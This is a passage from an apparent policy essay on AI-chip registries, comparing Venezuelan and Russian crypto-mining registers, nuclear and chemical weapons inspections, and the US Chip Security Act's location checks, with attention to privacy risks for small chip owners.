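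A register can still make miners easier to find. It saves the police from searching and covers people whose electricity use looks normal. Venezuela also told licensed miners to work through a state mining pool. A pool combines the work of many machines and divides the coins among their owners, so whoever runs it can see how much each member contributes and can withhold payment. The equivalent for AI chips would be a rule that every job must run through a government scheduler.

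In 2023 the authorities arrested the head of the regulator that kept the register, as part of a corruption scandal. The central accusations concerned missing money from oil sales, not extortion using the register's data. But every registered miner had given their details to an agency under that leadership and could not take them back. Value the Markets' *Venezuela Cracks Down on Illegal Bitcoin Mining Operations* reports that the government now treats all mining as illegal. A government that bans mining can use its old register of licensed miners to decide where to search.

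### Russia's electricity limit

Russia legalised mining in November 2024 and exempted small miners from registration. Companies and sole traders must join a register at the Federal Tax Service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia cracks down on 'illegal' cryptomining with prison terms*. Private individuals who use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a month need not register. Anyone who exceeds that must register as an entrepreneur, according to Alper's *Russia Caps Private Crypto Mining Electricity Usage at 6,000kWh Per Month*.

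The limit allows an average draw of about 8.3 kilowatts over a 30-day month:

6,000 kWh ÷ 720 hours ≈ 8.3 kW

That is enough for 11 H100s at their full 700 watts each, ignoring cooling and the rest of the server. The researcher with four H100s would use about 2,000 kWh a month at full load, a third of the limit. Unlike a count of chips, an electricity limit can rely on existing meters and doesn't require anyone to list their hardware. Its effect would also change over time in the opposite direction to that of a fixed TPP limit. As chips become more efficient, 6,000 kWh supports more computation, so the exemption would cover owners with more and more computing power unless officials lowered the limit.

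Russia's exemption covers registration but not reporting, so exempt miners must still tell the tax service what they have mined. In February 2026 the service said that about 1,500 registered companies and sole traders and 4,000 exempt individuals were doing so, according to CryptoRank. A chip registry could likewise end up with records on more small holders than large operators if small holders had to file a declaration to prove that they were small.

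### How Russia finds unregistered miners

Electricity use is the main way to detect miners in Russia too. In August 2026 the central bank warned people not to mine at home in regions that ban it, because information about excessive power use in residential areas goes to the tax service and prosecutors, according to *В Центробанке призвали не заниматься домашним майнингом криптовалют* (2026) in the parliamentary newspaper Парламентская газета. Grid operators also receive data from the register, according to BeInCrypto's *Russia Expands Crypto Mining Registry Requirements to Include IP Addresses*. They can compare it with electricity use to look for heavy users who are missing from the register.

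Data centres that host miners are another source of information about them. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that these centres must register and disclose who uses their facilities. This requirement resembles the duty on recipients of H200-class chips to identify their remote customers, and it would cover even someone who rents a single shelf.

Large miners can still hide for a while. CNews' *У депутата обнаружена нелегальная майнинг-ферма, замаскированная под пасеку* (July 2026) described a mining site in a forest, disguised as an apiary. A politician from Krasnoyarsk had founded the company that ran it, and the authorities froze his assets and his business partner's. People with political connections may expect to escape such a rule, although this politician did not escape it.

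### From tax register to bans

Russia's rules have expanded steadily since 2024. In 2025 the authorities added a register of mining equipment, according to The Block's *Russia rolls out crypto mining equipment registry amid crackdown on illegal miners*. By then, six regions had banned mining until March 2031 because of power shortages. By June 2026 the number had risen to ten, according to Москва 24's *Криптомайнинг в Московском регионе предложили запретить с 1 июля* (2026). On 15 August a ban until 2032 took effect in Moscow, the surrounding region and parts of Kursk region, according to the state news agency РИА Новости's *В Москве и Подмосковье вступает в силу запрет майнинга криптовалют* (2026). The central bank's warning suggests that home miners in these places cannot rely on the 6,000 kWh allowance.

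Since 30 May 2026, registered miners have also had to list the external internet addresses through which their machines connect. Acsour's *New requirements for miners from May 30*, a consultancy's guide, says the duty also applies to miners who registered earlier, who had until 5 June to comply. Officials can use an internet address to match a register entry to network traffic, which they cannot do with a name and a tax number. Draft amendments would add prison terms of up to five years for illegal mining.

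The register is closed to the public, and BeInCrypto says that only state bodies with an approved need may request its data. This protects miners from burglars and competitors, but not from the state. Cryptonews' *Putin Signs Second Russian Crypto Mining Law* reports that the law lets the Federal Security Service, the country's main security agency, see miners' transaction data. Reports on the Russian register describe these wide powers but, so far, no extortion like that in Venezuela. The clearer danger is that the rules for registered miners will expand. In less than two years, people who had registered to pay tax also had to disclose their internet connections, and some were no longer allowed to mine in their region at all.

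### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

Mining machines and AI chips are both expensive and easy to resell, so they attract thieves and corrupt officials. Both also use a lot of electricity, which an electricity company can notice. A four-chip server that runs day and night may stand out on a household meter. Owners of AI chips in a country like Venezuela would have good reason to fear a visit from the police.

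Electricity readings are less useful for finding AI chips than for finding miners. A miner earns nothing when the machines are idle and therefore runs them constantly, while a researcher may use a server for a few hours and then turn it off. Officials can also learn little from the readings about what a server is used for, since training a model and rendering films use electricity in similar ways. A registry would therefore help officials more in finding small owners of AI chips than in finding miners, which makes an exemption more valuable to those owners.

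Governments also track cryptocurrency miners and AI chips for different reasons. Venezuela and Russia wanted to protect their power grids, and Russia also wanted to tax the coins. Even a hobbyist miner uses some power and earns some coins, so officials have some reason to pursue one. Officials who track AI chips to stop smuggling or very large training runs have no such reason to pursue someone with four chips, unless there are signs that the owner is pooling or reselling them. If they keep asking for details about such small owners without those signs, they probably want the information for something else.

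The mining registers were national, so neither case shows what would happen if a foreign government could query the data. Foreign access would add more possible abusers, but it might also restrain domestic ones if an international body could refuse to collect home addresses or could audit a state's searches. Rules for an international registry would not have stopped Venezuela's secret police, however, because they took their information from the power company.

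## Weapons inspections, spying and exemptions for small holders

An international chip registry would let foreign officials see the kind of records that the mining registers kept within the country. States that join nuclear and chemical weapons treaties already accept similar access. They tell an international body what they have and where, and its inspectors check. For decades, governments have feared that the inspectors, or someone working through them, would use this access to spy. There is good evidence that this happened in Iraq in the 1990s. Iran has made similar but unproven accusations since 2025.

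### American spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of weapons of mass destruction. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own and borrowed staff and equipment from governments. In early 1996 it began eavesdropping on Iraqi communications with American help, to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. UNSCOM's first chairman, Rolf Ekeus, called such work "special collection missions". Barton Gellman of the Washington Post reported that Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA in September 1996 that US agencies were not sharing everything they had collected.

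The United States could withhold recordings from UNSCOM because it received them first. A listening device that UNSCOM used in 1998 sent its recordings by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which relayed some of them to UNSCOM, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in the Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*. In January 1999 an unnamed US official admitted that the United States had collected some military information while taking part in the inspections.

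In March, a more serious report, *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999), said that US intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in UN teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. American technicians hid antennas in equipment they had installed and used them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that this operation, unlike the joint eavesdropping, had nothing to do with UNSCOM's search for banned weapons. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and insisted that all of it supported UNSCOM, but refused to comment on whether UNSCOM had been told.

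The joint eavesdropping is well established, since the US government confirmed it. The evidence for the secret operation comes from Gellman's sources and documents, which the White House did not directly contradict. The claim that UNSCOM's data helped the United States choose bombing targets in December 1998 has less support. *Spies in UNSCOM*, published in the left-wing Australian newspaper Green Left, cites press reports that it did. An article on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (1999) also says that the Americans wanted information for future bombing, but notes that newspapers disagreed about which agencies had taken part and how.

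Iraq also spied on the inspectors, bugging their hotel rooms, conference rooms and offices to learn which sites they would visit next, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*. A chip inspectorate would have to hide its plans from the states it inspected and keep those states' records secret from everyone else.

The scandal badly damaged UNSCOM, and the Security Council replaced it in December 1999. Chip inspectors could become dependent on one government in the same way, because few countries design advanced chips or have the skills to check them. If chips sent their signed replies to an American server, which forwarded a selection to the international body, the other members would have to trust the United States as UNSCOM did. To avoid this, the international body could run its own servers and let each state examine any device that inspectors bring into the country. Spies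 could still join the staff, but they would find it harder to bring in hidden antennas.

### Iran's accusations against the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps confidential records of nuclear sites and materials. In June 2025, shortly before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, an Iranian outlet published documents that supposedly came from Israel. Iran used them to accuse the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of cooperating with Israel. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in them, but Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and not a neutral source.

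The accusations multiplied after the bombing. Iran's parliament said the agency had given Israel and the United States intelligence that helped them attack nuclear sites and key personnel, according to Iran International, a news outlet critical of the Iranian government. One senior lawmaker claimed that Iran had found "suspicious espionage chips" in inspectors' shoes. JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) reported that 221 of the 223 members present in parliament voted to suspend cooperation, and that President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law in July. Pezeshkian was more cautious and said only that Israel may have obtained information from inspectors, according to the Kurdish news site Rudaw.

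In Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025), Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, claimed more specifically that the first site hit was a plant that made fuel plates for a research reactor, and that only the IAEA had information about its location. An IAEA report (2025) does list a fuel-plate plant among the facilities hit. But the rest of his claim cannot be literally true, because the Iranians who built and ran the plant also knew where it was. Israel also had other sources. In 2018 its agents raided Iran's nuclear archive, and the Jerusalem Post notes that the IAEA got much of its own information about Iran's programme from that raid. Grossi called the accusations "lies" and said that the bombed sites were well known to the public.

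In May 2025 the IAEA told member states that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. In a note reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran called this slander and said the agency had offered no proof. The agency made its finding in a confidential report, so outsiders cannot easily judge this dispute either.

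The same note defends Iran's refusal to admit certain experienced inspectors. Iran said its agreement with the agency gave it this right, and that it could not fully trust inspectors from the European states behind a resolution against it. A chip treaty would probably need a similar right, since no government would knowingly admit another country's intelligence officer. The treaty could limit how many inspectors a state may refuse each year, so that no state could use the right to block inspections altogether.

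Iran's state news agency was still repeating the accusation on 8 September 2026, after the events that prompted it had passed (IRNA, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*, 2026). A day later, Iran's ambassador gave the IAEA's board a different reason for refusing access. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) said that the renewed war had made safe inspections impossible and that the IAEA had already withdrawn its inspectors. Even an unproven leak can help a government justify ending inspections, especially when its enemies have bombed the inspected sites. A chip agency could prepare for such accusations by recording who opens each file and letting an outside auditor check the log, which would be more convincing than a denial.

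### Whether a site list helps an attacker

Data centres are already military targets. The day after the United States and Israel opened the 2026 war, Iran attacked American data centres in the Gulf with swarms of drones, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. Amazon could not restore its Bahrain facility or one zone in the United Arab Emirates and had customers move their work to other regions, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that some customers lost data permanently. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub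 in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (TechSpot, 2026).

Iran found these buildings when no international chip registry existed, and satellites can spot large data centres anyway. A registry could still help an attacker decide which building to hit first, because it would list the number of chips at each address. It would also include smaller sites that satellites miss. If an owner moved its surviving chips after an attack, the next update would reveal their new location.

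Iran and the IAEA faced this last problem during the bombing. On 13 June 2025 Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material from a safeguarded site. Both had good reasons, since an undeclared transfer could hide a weapons programme and a leaked declaration could reveal the material's new location to the attackers.

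In November 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board asked Iran for information about its enriched uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A chip treaty should therefore settle in advance what happens to location reports during a war. For example, a state could lodge a sealed declaration that inspectors may open only after the fighting stops. In peacetime the central registry could list only the region and approximate size of each site, and the state could withhold the address until an inspection.

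### The Small Quantities Protocol

Nuclear inspections also provide a precedent for exempting small holders. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must report their nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors verify it. Many of these states have hardly any nuclear material. In 1974 the agency published a standard Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures for states with so little.

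The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013) lists the limits. A state may have up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of depleted uranium, which is less radioactive, and 20 tonnes of thorium. For plutonium and enriched uranium together, the limit is 1 kilogram. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and the agency counts enriched uranium according to that share:

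- 20 per cent or more: counted weight = weight × enrichment
- below 20 per cent: counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment²

For uranium enriched to 5 per cent, each kilogram counts as 5 × 0.05², or 0.0125 kilograms. The state can therefore have far more of it than of weapons-grade material:

| Material | Amount that reaches the 1 kg limit |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90 per cent | 1.1 kg |
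| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent | 5 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 5 per cent | 80 kg |

TPP has no such weighting. Four chips, each a quarter as powerful as an H100, have the same total TPP as one H100, although they are usually less useful for a large training run. A chip rule could copy the squared term, so that each weaker chip counted as a sixteenth of an H100. That would spare many owners of gaming computers, but it would also tempt evaders to buy weaker chips in bulk, because 16 of them would count as one H100 while having the raw power of four.

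### Why the IAEA tightened the exemption

The basic flaw in the original protocol was that a state did not have to report what nuclear material it had at the start, and inspectors had no right to check whether it qualified for the exemption. To qualify, a state also could not have nuclear material in any facility, such as a reactor, but it could build one without telling the agency until six months before bringing the material in.

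In 2005, 76 states had these protocols in force, and the agency's board concluded that the protocols weakened the inspection system. The board kept the exemption but changed its terms, as the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) records. A state that has a nuclear facility, or has decided to build one, no longer qualifies. Exempt states must now submit an initial report on all their nuclear material, tell the agency as soon as they decide to build a facility, and accept some inspections.

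The board could not impose these terms on states that already had a protocol. Each had to agree through an exchange of letters, and some never did. At the end of 2024, 15 of the 190 states under safeguards still had the original version, according to the IAEA. The agency no longer draws conclusions about whether nuclear material in those states has stayed in peaceful use. In June 2026 the European Union was still urging the remaining states to update or give up their protocols, according to the EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. A chip treaty that starts with a loose exemption could have the same trouble tightening it, unless members can change the threshold without renegotiating with each state.

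The revised protocol works better for governments than it would for individuals. A government can file a short report without disclosing anyone's home address. If a researcher with four H100s had to declare them and admit inspectors to prove there were no others, the exemption would protect very little of their privacy.

The duty to announce a planned facility would be easier to apply to data centres. Anyone building a large one must arrange a power supply long before the chips arrive. A notice at that stage would alert inspectors early and reveal nothing about people who never build a large data centre.

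The protocol exempts a state from most international inspection, but the state must still keep a national system for accounting for nuclear material, so hospitals and factories still have to report to their own government. A similar exemption for chips would not protect owners under an oppressive government, who have more to fear from their own police than from international inspectors. To protect them, an exemption would have to limit what the national authority collects as well as what it sends abroad.

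### Chemical thresholds

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention sets its thresholds for individual sites instead of whole countries. Its Verification Annex sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 includes several toxic chemicals and many ingredients for weapons. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics.

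| Chemical | A site must be declared above | Routine inspections begin above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for medicine or research | 100 g a year | The same level |
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg a year | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other listed toxic chemicals | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes |

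No state may have more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The 100-gram allowance for these chemicals doesn't cover work on protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks. The Convention also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, generally above 200 tonnes a year, which is two million times the 100-gram allowance.

Chips are harder to sort by danger than chemicals such as sarin, which is lethal whoever has it. The danger from chips depends mainly on how many work together and what they run. An H100 can be used to train a weapons model or a weather model, but it can do little of either on its own. Draft AI treaties therefore set their thresholds by quantity of computing power. They could still follow chemical weapons rules in setting a higher threshold for inspection than for declaration, so that a medium-sized operator would report its chips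 but not normally be inspected.

Two other features of the chemical rules would help small users. Sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical must declare it, but factories that only buy and use it need not. Producers also report their output in broad bands, such as 30 to 200 tonnes or 200 to 1,000 tonnes. A chip registry could place a data centre in a band of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would know roughly how much computing power to expect, but competitors who obtained the entry could not work out exactly how fast the owner was expanding.

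### What chemical inspectors may learn

The Convention's confidentiality annex requires the inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to request only the information it needs. Its staff may see confidential records only if their work requires it, and they must sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The inspectorate must store information, as far as possible, in a form that does not directly identify the facility. Plans and photographs needed only for inspections of one site may be kept locked up at that site.

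All of these rules could apply to chips with little change. The five-year secrecy agreement would address Sastry and colleagues' worry about regulators who move to a rival developer. The annex is less helpful against governments, because it entitles member states to receive each other's declarations routinely so that they can judge compliance, and relies on them to keep the contents secret. A chip treaty that copied this would give every member a list of the others' data centres. It would be safer to give members the inspectors' conclusions and keep the underlying list with the agency.

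Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, managed access lets a state protect secrets during a challenge inspection, which another member can demand at short notice if it suspects a violation. Staff at the site may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit chemical tests to checking for listed chemicals and their breakdown products, and ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. If the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how well these measures work between hostile governments.

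Covering equipment and choosing what to inspect at random would suit the serial-number audits that Shavit proposes, because inspectors can do them without seeing a screen. Logging off the computers would be a problem only if inspectors needed to know what the chips were running, because it would hide that information. In that case, the best compromise might be a limited test, like the one for listed chemicals, if the inspectors' equipment could give the yes-or-no answer that Sastry and colleagues hope for.

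### Resale and the number of owners

Almost anyone can use an AI chip, whereas nuclear material and the most dangerous chemicals have few lawful buyers. A chip can also change hands several times before it wears out. Inspectors can learn a lot about a chemical plant from an annual declaration because the plant stays where it is. But a chip dealer could declare 500 chips in January, acquire 5,000 in February and sell them before the next declaration was due. A chip rule would therefore have to count the most chips an owner had at any time and require records of large sales between declarations.

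Chip inspectors would also have many more places to check than the IAEA does. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. In Koopmanschap and Barten's count, smaller and unknown owners hold 3.36 million chips. If they had 100 each on average, there would be 33,600 such owners, about 26 times the number of places the IAEA covered. Inspectors could visit a random sample, but negotiating terms of access with every small owner, as the IAEA does with states, would be impractical.

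The Small Quantities Protocol has never suspended the duty to report imports and exports of nuclear material, even for states with very little. That rule suits goods that are easy to resell. A chip treaty could exempt small owners from registering the chips they keep, while requiring exporters to report chips that leave the country. The researcher with four H100s would then appear in no international record unless they sent the chips abroad. Catching split purchases within one country would still depend on dealers' records.

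## The Chip Security Act and location checks

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether advanced AI chips sold abroad have been diverted. An inspector could visit, a trusted company could certify that the chip is still in place, or the chip could answer a timed signal. The requirement would apply only outside the United States, so foreign owners would face checks that American owners would not.

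Supporters of the bill point to how little BIS can do now. Smuggled chips pass through many companies and countries, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as having far too few resources to follow them. Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the bill, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them.

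### Four versions of the bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored a companion, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Senate bill would give Commerce 180 days to require every covered chip to have a location-verification mechanism before export. Licence holders would have to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce would also study stronger mechanisms and have to impose any it found appropriate.

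A 15 July draft of the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to one year and accepted more kinds of evidence. The evidence could be periodic on-site audits, periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that all the chips under its control were accounted for, or a "ping", a timed signal between the chip and a server at a known place. An operator that let inspectors count its chips would therefore not need the chips to report over a network.

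On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the substitute's main passages. The 2025 bill required a mechanism that could establish where a chip was. Under the substitute, the mechanism only has to give a yes or no answer on whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", and stronger mechanisms are optional.

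Huizenga then offered the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. Commerce would first assess which mechanisms work and what they cost, and report to Congress within 210 days of enactment. It would have to propose a rule within 270 days of enactment and issue the final one within a year. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, these deadlines would fall in late July, late September and late December 2027.

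| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 substitute | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, after an assessment |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Verify location, by audit, certification, ping or other means | Show whether the chip was illegally diverted | The same, as far as the assessment recommends |
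| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

The June amendment gives Commerce more discretion than the committee's March text. The March text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the amendment requires it only as far as Commerce itself recommends, so if Commerce recommended little, it would not have to require much. The March text also required companies to report to BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the amendment, the final rule "may include" that requirement.

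Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, thinks the deadlines are far too long and calculates that stronger mechanisms might not arrive until four years after the Act passes. Rehman also rightly objects that the audits are only "periodic", because an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspector arrives. The sampling that Shavit proposed for a chip registry works only if the owner cannot predict which chips an inspector will ask for. Unannounced audits reveal no more than announced ones in a data centre, but they are much more intrusive in someone's home.

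### Where the bill stands

Huizenga had already drafted the bill as an amendment to other House legislation in August 2025 (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). In July 2026, Beijing objected to a move to add the bill and two other export-control bills to the annual defence act, citing concerns about global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

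House and Senate leaders have since agreed to include all three bills. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling his endorsement significant because he had not publicly supported the bills before. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act is now likely to become law. As of 6 December it was still a bill, and its final wording may differ from the June amendment.

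### Which chips and which owners

The 2025 bill covered whole export-control classes, mainly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. These classes depend largely on TPP, and a powerful gaming card can reach the threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs about 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity:

660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285

That is above the threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in 2023, so a shop in Berlin importing the card for gamers could have needed a location check on each card.

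Later versions remove this problem. The July 2025 draft let Commerce narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centres. The U.S. House amendment goes further and excludes any chip that the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed for data centres, along with ordinary central processors and network-switch chips. As with Intel's serial numbers for servers, the manufacturer determines before the sale whether a chip is covered, so a person buying a gaming card would not have to do anything.

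The exemption's weakness is that it covers gaming cards even when somebody buys 5,000 of them for AI training, like the bulk buyers O'Gara and colleagues describe. Commerce would have to keep revising its list, but the amendment requires this in order to keep other chips off it, and does not mention adding gaming cards that turn up in data centres.

None of the three texts from May 2025, July 2025 and June 2026 sets a minimum quantity, so a single exported H100 is subject to the same duty as a shipment of 100,000. The duty would not cover the researcher with four H100s at home if they lived in Boston, but it would if they lived in Lisbon and imported the chips after the rule took effect. It also applies to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country, so it could cover older chips when their owners resell them.

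The choice of mechanisms also favours large operators. An American cloud company could certify its own data centres abroad, and its chips would not have to send any signal. The researcher in Lisbon has no US headquarters and could rely on a certificate only if a company that Commerce trusted had continuous control of the chips. In practice, the researcher would probably have to let the chips send a location signal or accept a visit from an inspector, so a law aimed at commercial-scale diversion could collect the most personal information from the smallest operators.

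Commerce could correct this without new legislation. Under the amendment, it may vary the mechanisms by region and by party according to the risk of diversion, and it must seek public comments on who should be subject to the duty. It could, for example, accept a dealer's record of sale for anyone with no more than four chips and investigate only if the same buyer appeared in several dealers' records. But a later secretary could withdraw such a rule, so it would be less secure than an exemption in the Act.

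### What a reply time shows

A ping measures distance by timing a chip's reply. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server stops the timer, checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and uses the elapsed time to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server.

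Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond (ms), two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so the distance is at most half of what light could cover in the measured time:

maximum distance = reply time × 200 km per ms ÷ 2

A reply after 4 ms puts the chip within 4 × 200 ÷ 2 = 400 km of the server. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimate. A cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum to allow for radio links, which are faster than fibre. The limit for a 4 ms reply would then be 600 km.

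A limit this loose is often enough for export controls. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need nearly 20 ms to answer a server in Singapore through fibre, and a reply in 4 ms would show that the chip was somewhere else. The method works less well near a border. The Chinese city of Nanning is only about 330 km from Hanoi, inside the 400 km circle. A server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 1.4 ms to show that a nearby chip was not in China, because the border is roughly 140 km away.

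Using more servers narrows the area where the chip could be. A single 400 km circle covers about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Spain. If a second server 600 km from the first also gets a reply in 4 ms, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area of about 73,000 square kilometres. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That precision requires a server close enough to get a reply in about a third of a millisecond. Determined chip holders may also find ways to falsify the results.

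Whoever places the servers therefore decides how much the check reveals. To protect privacy, an agency could use only as many servers as it needs to tell one country from another. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes the original idea as giving a general, country-level location, and adds that Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft. The Act, however, would let a government track chips that belong to others.

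### How a rough location identifies an owner

Even a location known only to within an area the size of Spain can help identify a chip's owner, because very few people there own an H100. The signed reply also identifies the chip. If an exporter's invoice links that chip's serial number to a buyer, officials know whose it is before checking its location. They can then use the ping to check whether the chip is still near the buyer's address. If the first reply comes from near Lisbon and a later one from near Warsaw, they learn that the owner has moved, sold the chip or sent it away.

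Even with the serial numbers removed, location reports could reveal where a small buyer has moved its chips. Suppose a server reports only how many chips replied from each region, and the sales records for one region list three buyers, with four, 60 and 5,000 chips. If that region's count falls by four in August and the next region's rises by four, anyone with both sets of records can make a good guess that the buyer with four chips moved them. A large operator would be no harder to identify, but its address is usually public already.

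A ping sent over the internet also reveals a network address, which can be more informative than the timing. The address may identify the owner's internet provider, which knows their street address. A server could delete the network address as soon as it calculates the distance, but the bill does not require this.

More frequent checks also reveal more about a chip's owner. A monthly ping shows that the chip has not left the country, while an hourly ping produces about 720 readings a month and shows when a home server is switched on, and so perhaps when its owner is working or away. The U.S. House amendment lets the Commerce Department set the frequency. If the final rule requires reports of failed checks, the amendment calls for it to allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. That allowance ought to cover people who turn their computers off for the summer.

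### The record Commerce may keep

Every full version of the bill since 2025 would let Commerce keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current end-user of each. This would in effect be a chip registry run by one government, covering owners in every country that buys American chips. Keeping the record is optional, but Rehman wants it to be compulsory, partly because a future AI treaty could use it for verification.

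Later versions of the bill softened the checks but expanded Commerce's power to collect information for this record. Under the 2025 bill, Commerce could demand the information only from holders of an export licence or other authorisation. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting the chips. If Commerce treats a data centre's customers as end-users, a security firm that guards a data centre in Malaysia could have to help identify that centre's customers.

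That is much more than some of the bill's supporters say they need. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as wanting each chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Such a tag needs only a serial number and a country. The dealer could keep the buyer's name, for example that of a researcher in Lisbon, and give it to investigators if the chip later turned up in Shenzhen.

The amendment requires Commerce to consult privacy experts, and to give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it designs stronger mechanisms. But that priority does not cover the first set of mechanisms or the record. The amendment also does not limit how long Commerce may keep an entry or which other agencies may see it. An intelligence agency could use the record to choose data centres to break into.

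The amendment also carries over two provisions of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One protects licence applications and some other export records from public release, which helps companies keep their secrets. The other exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies in court. Sastry and colleagues recommended judicial review as a protection against abuse, but under this exemption it would be weak even for Americans, and a foreign owner wrongly listed as a smuggler would have still less chance of correcting the entry.

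### Whether the checks would work

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, has also objected. Trade associations in the technology and chip industries argued in a letter that the method needed years of further review and validation on a global scale before it became compulsory.

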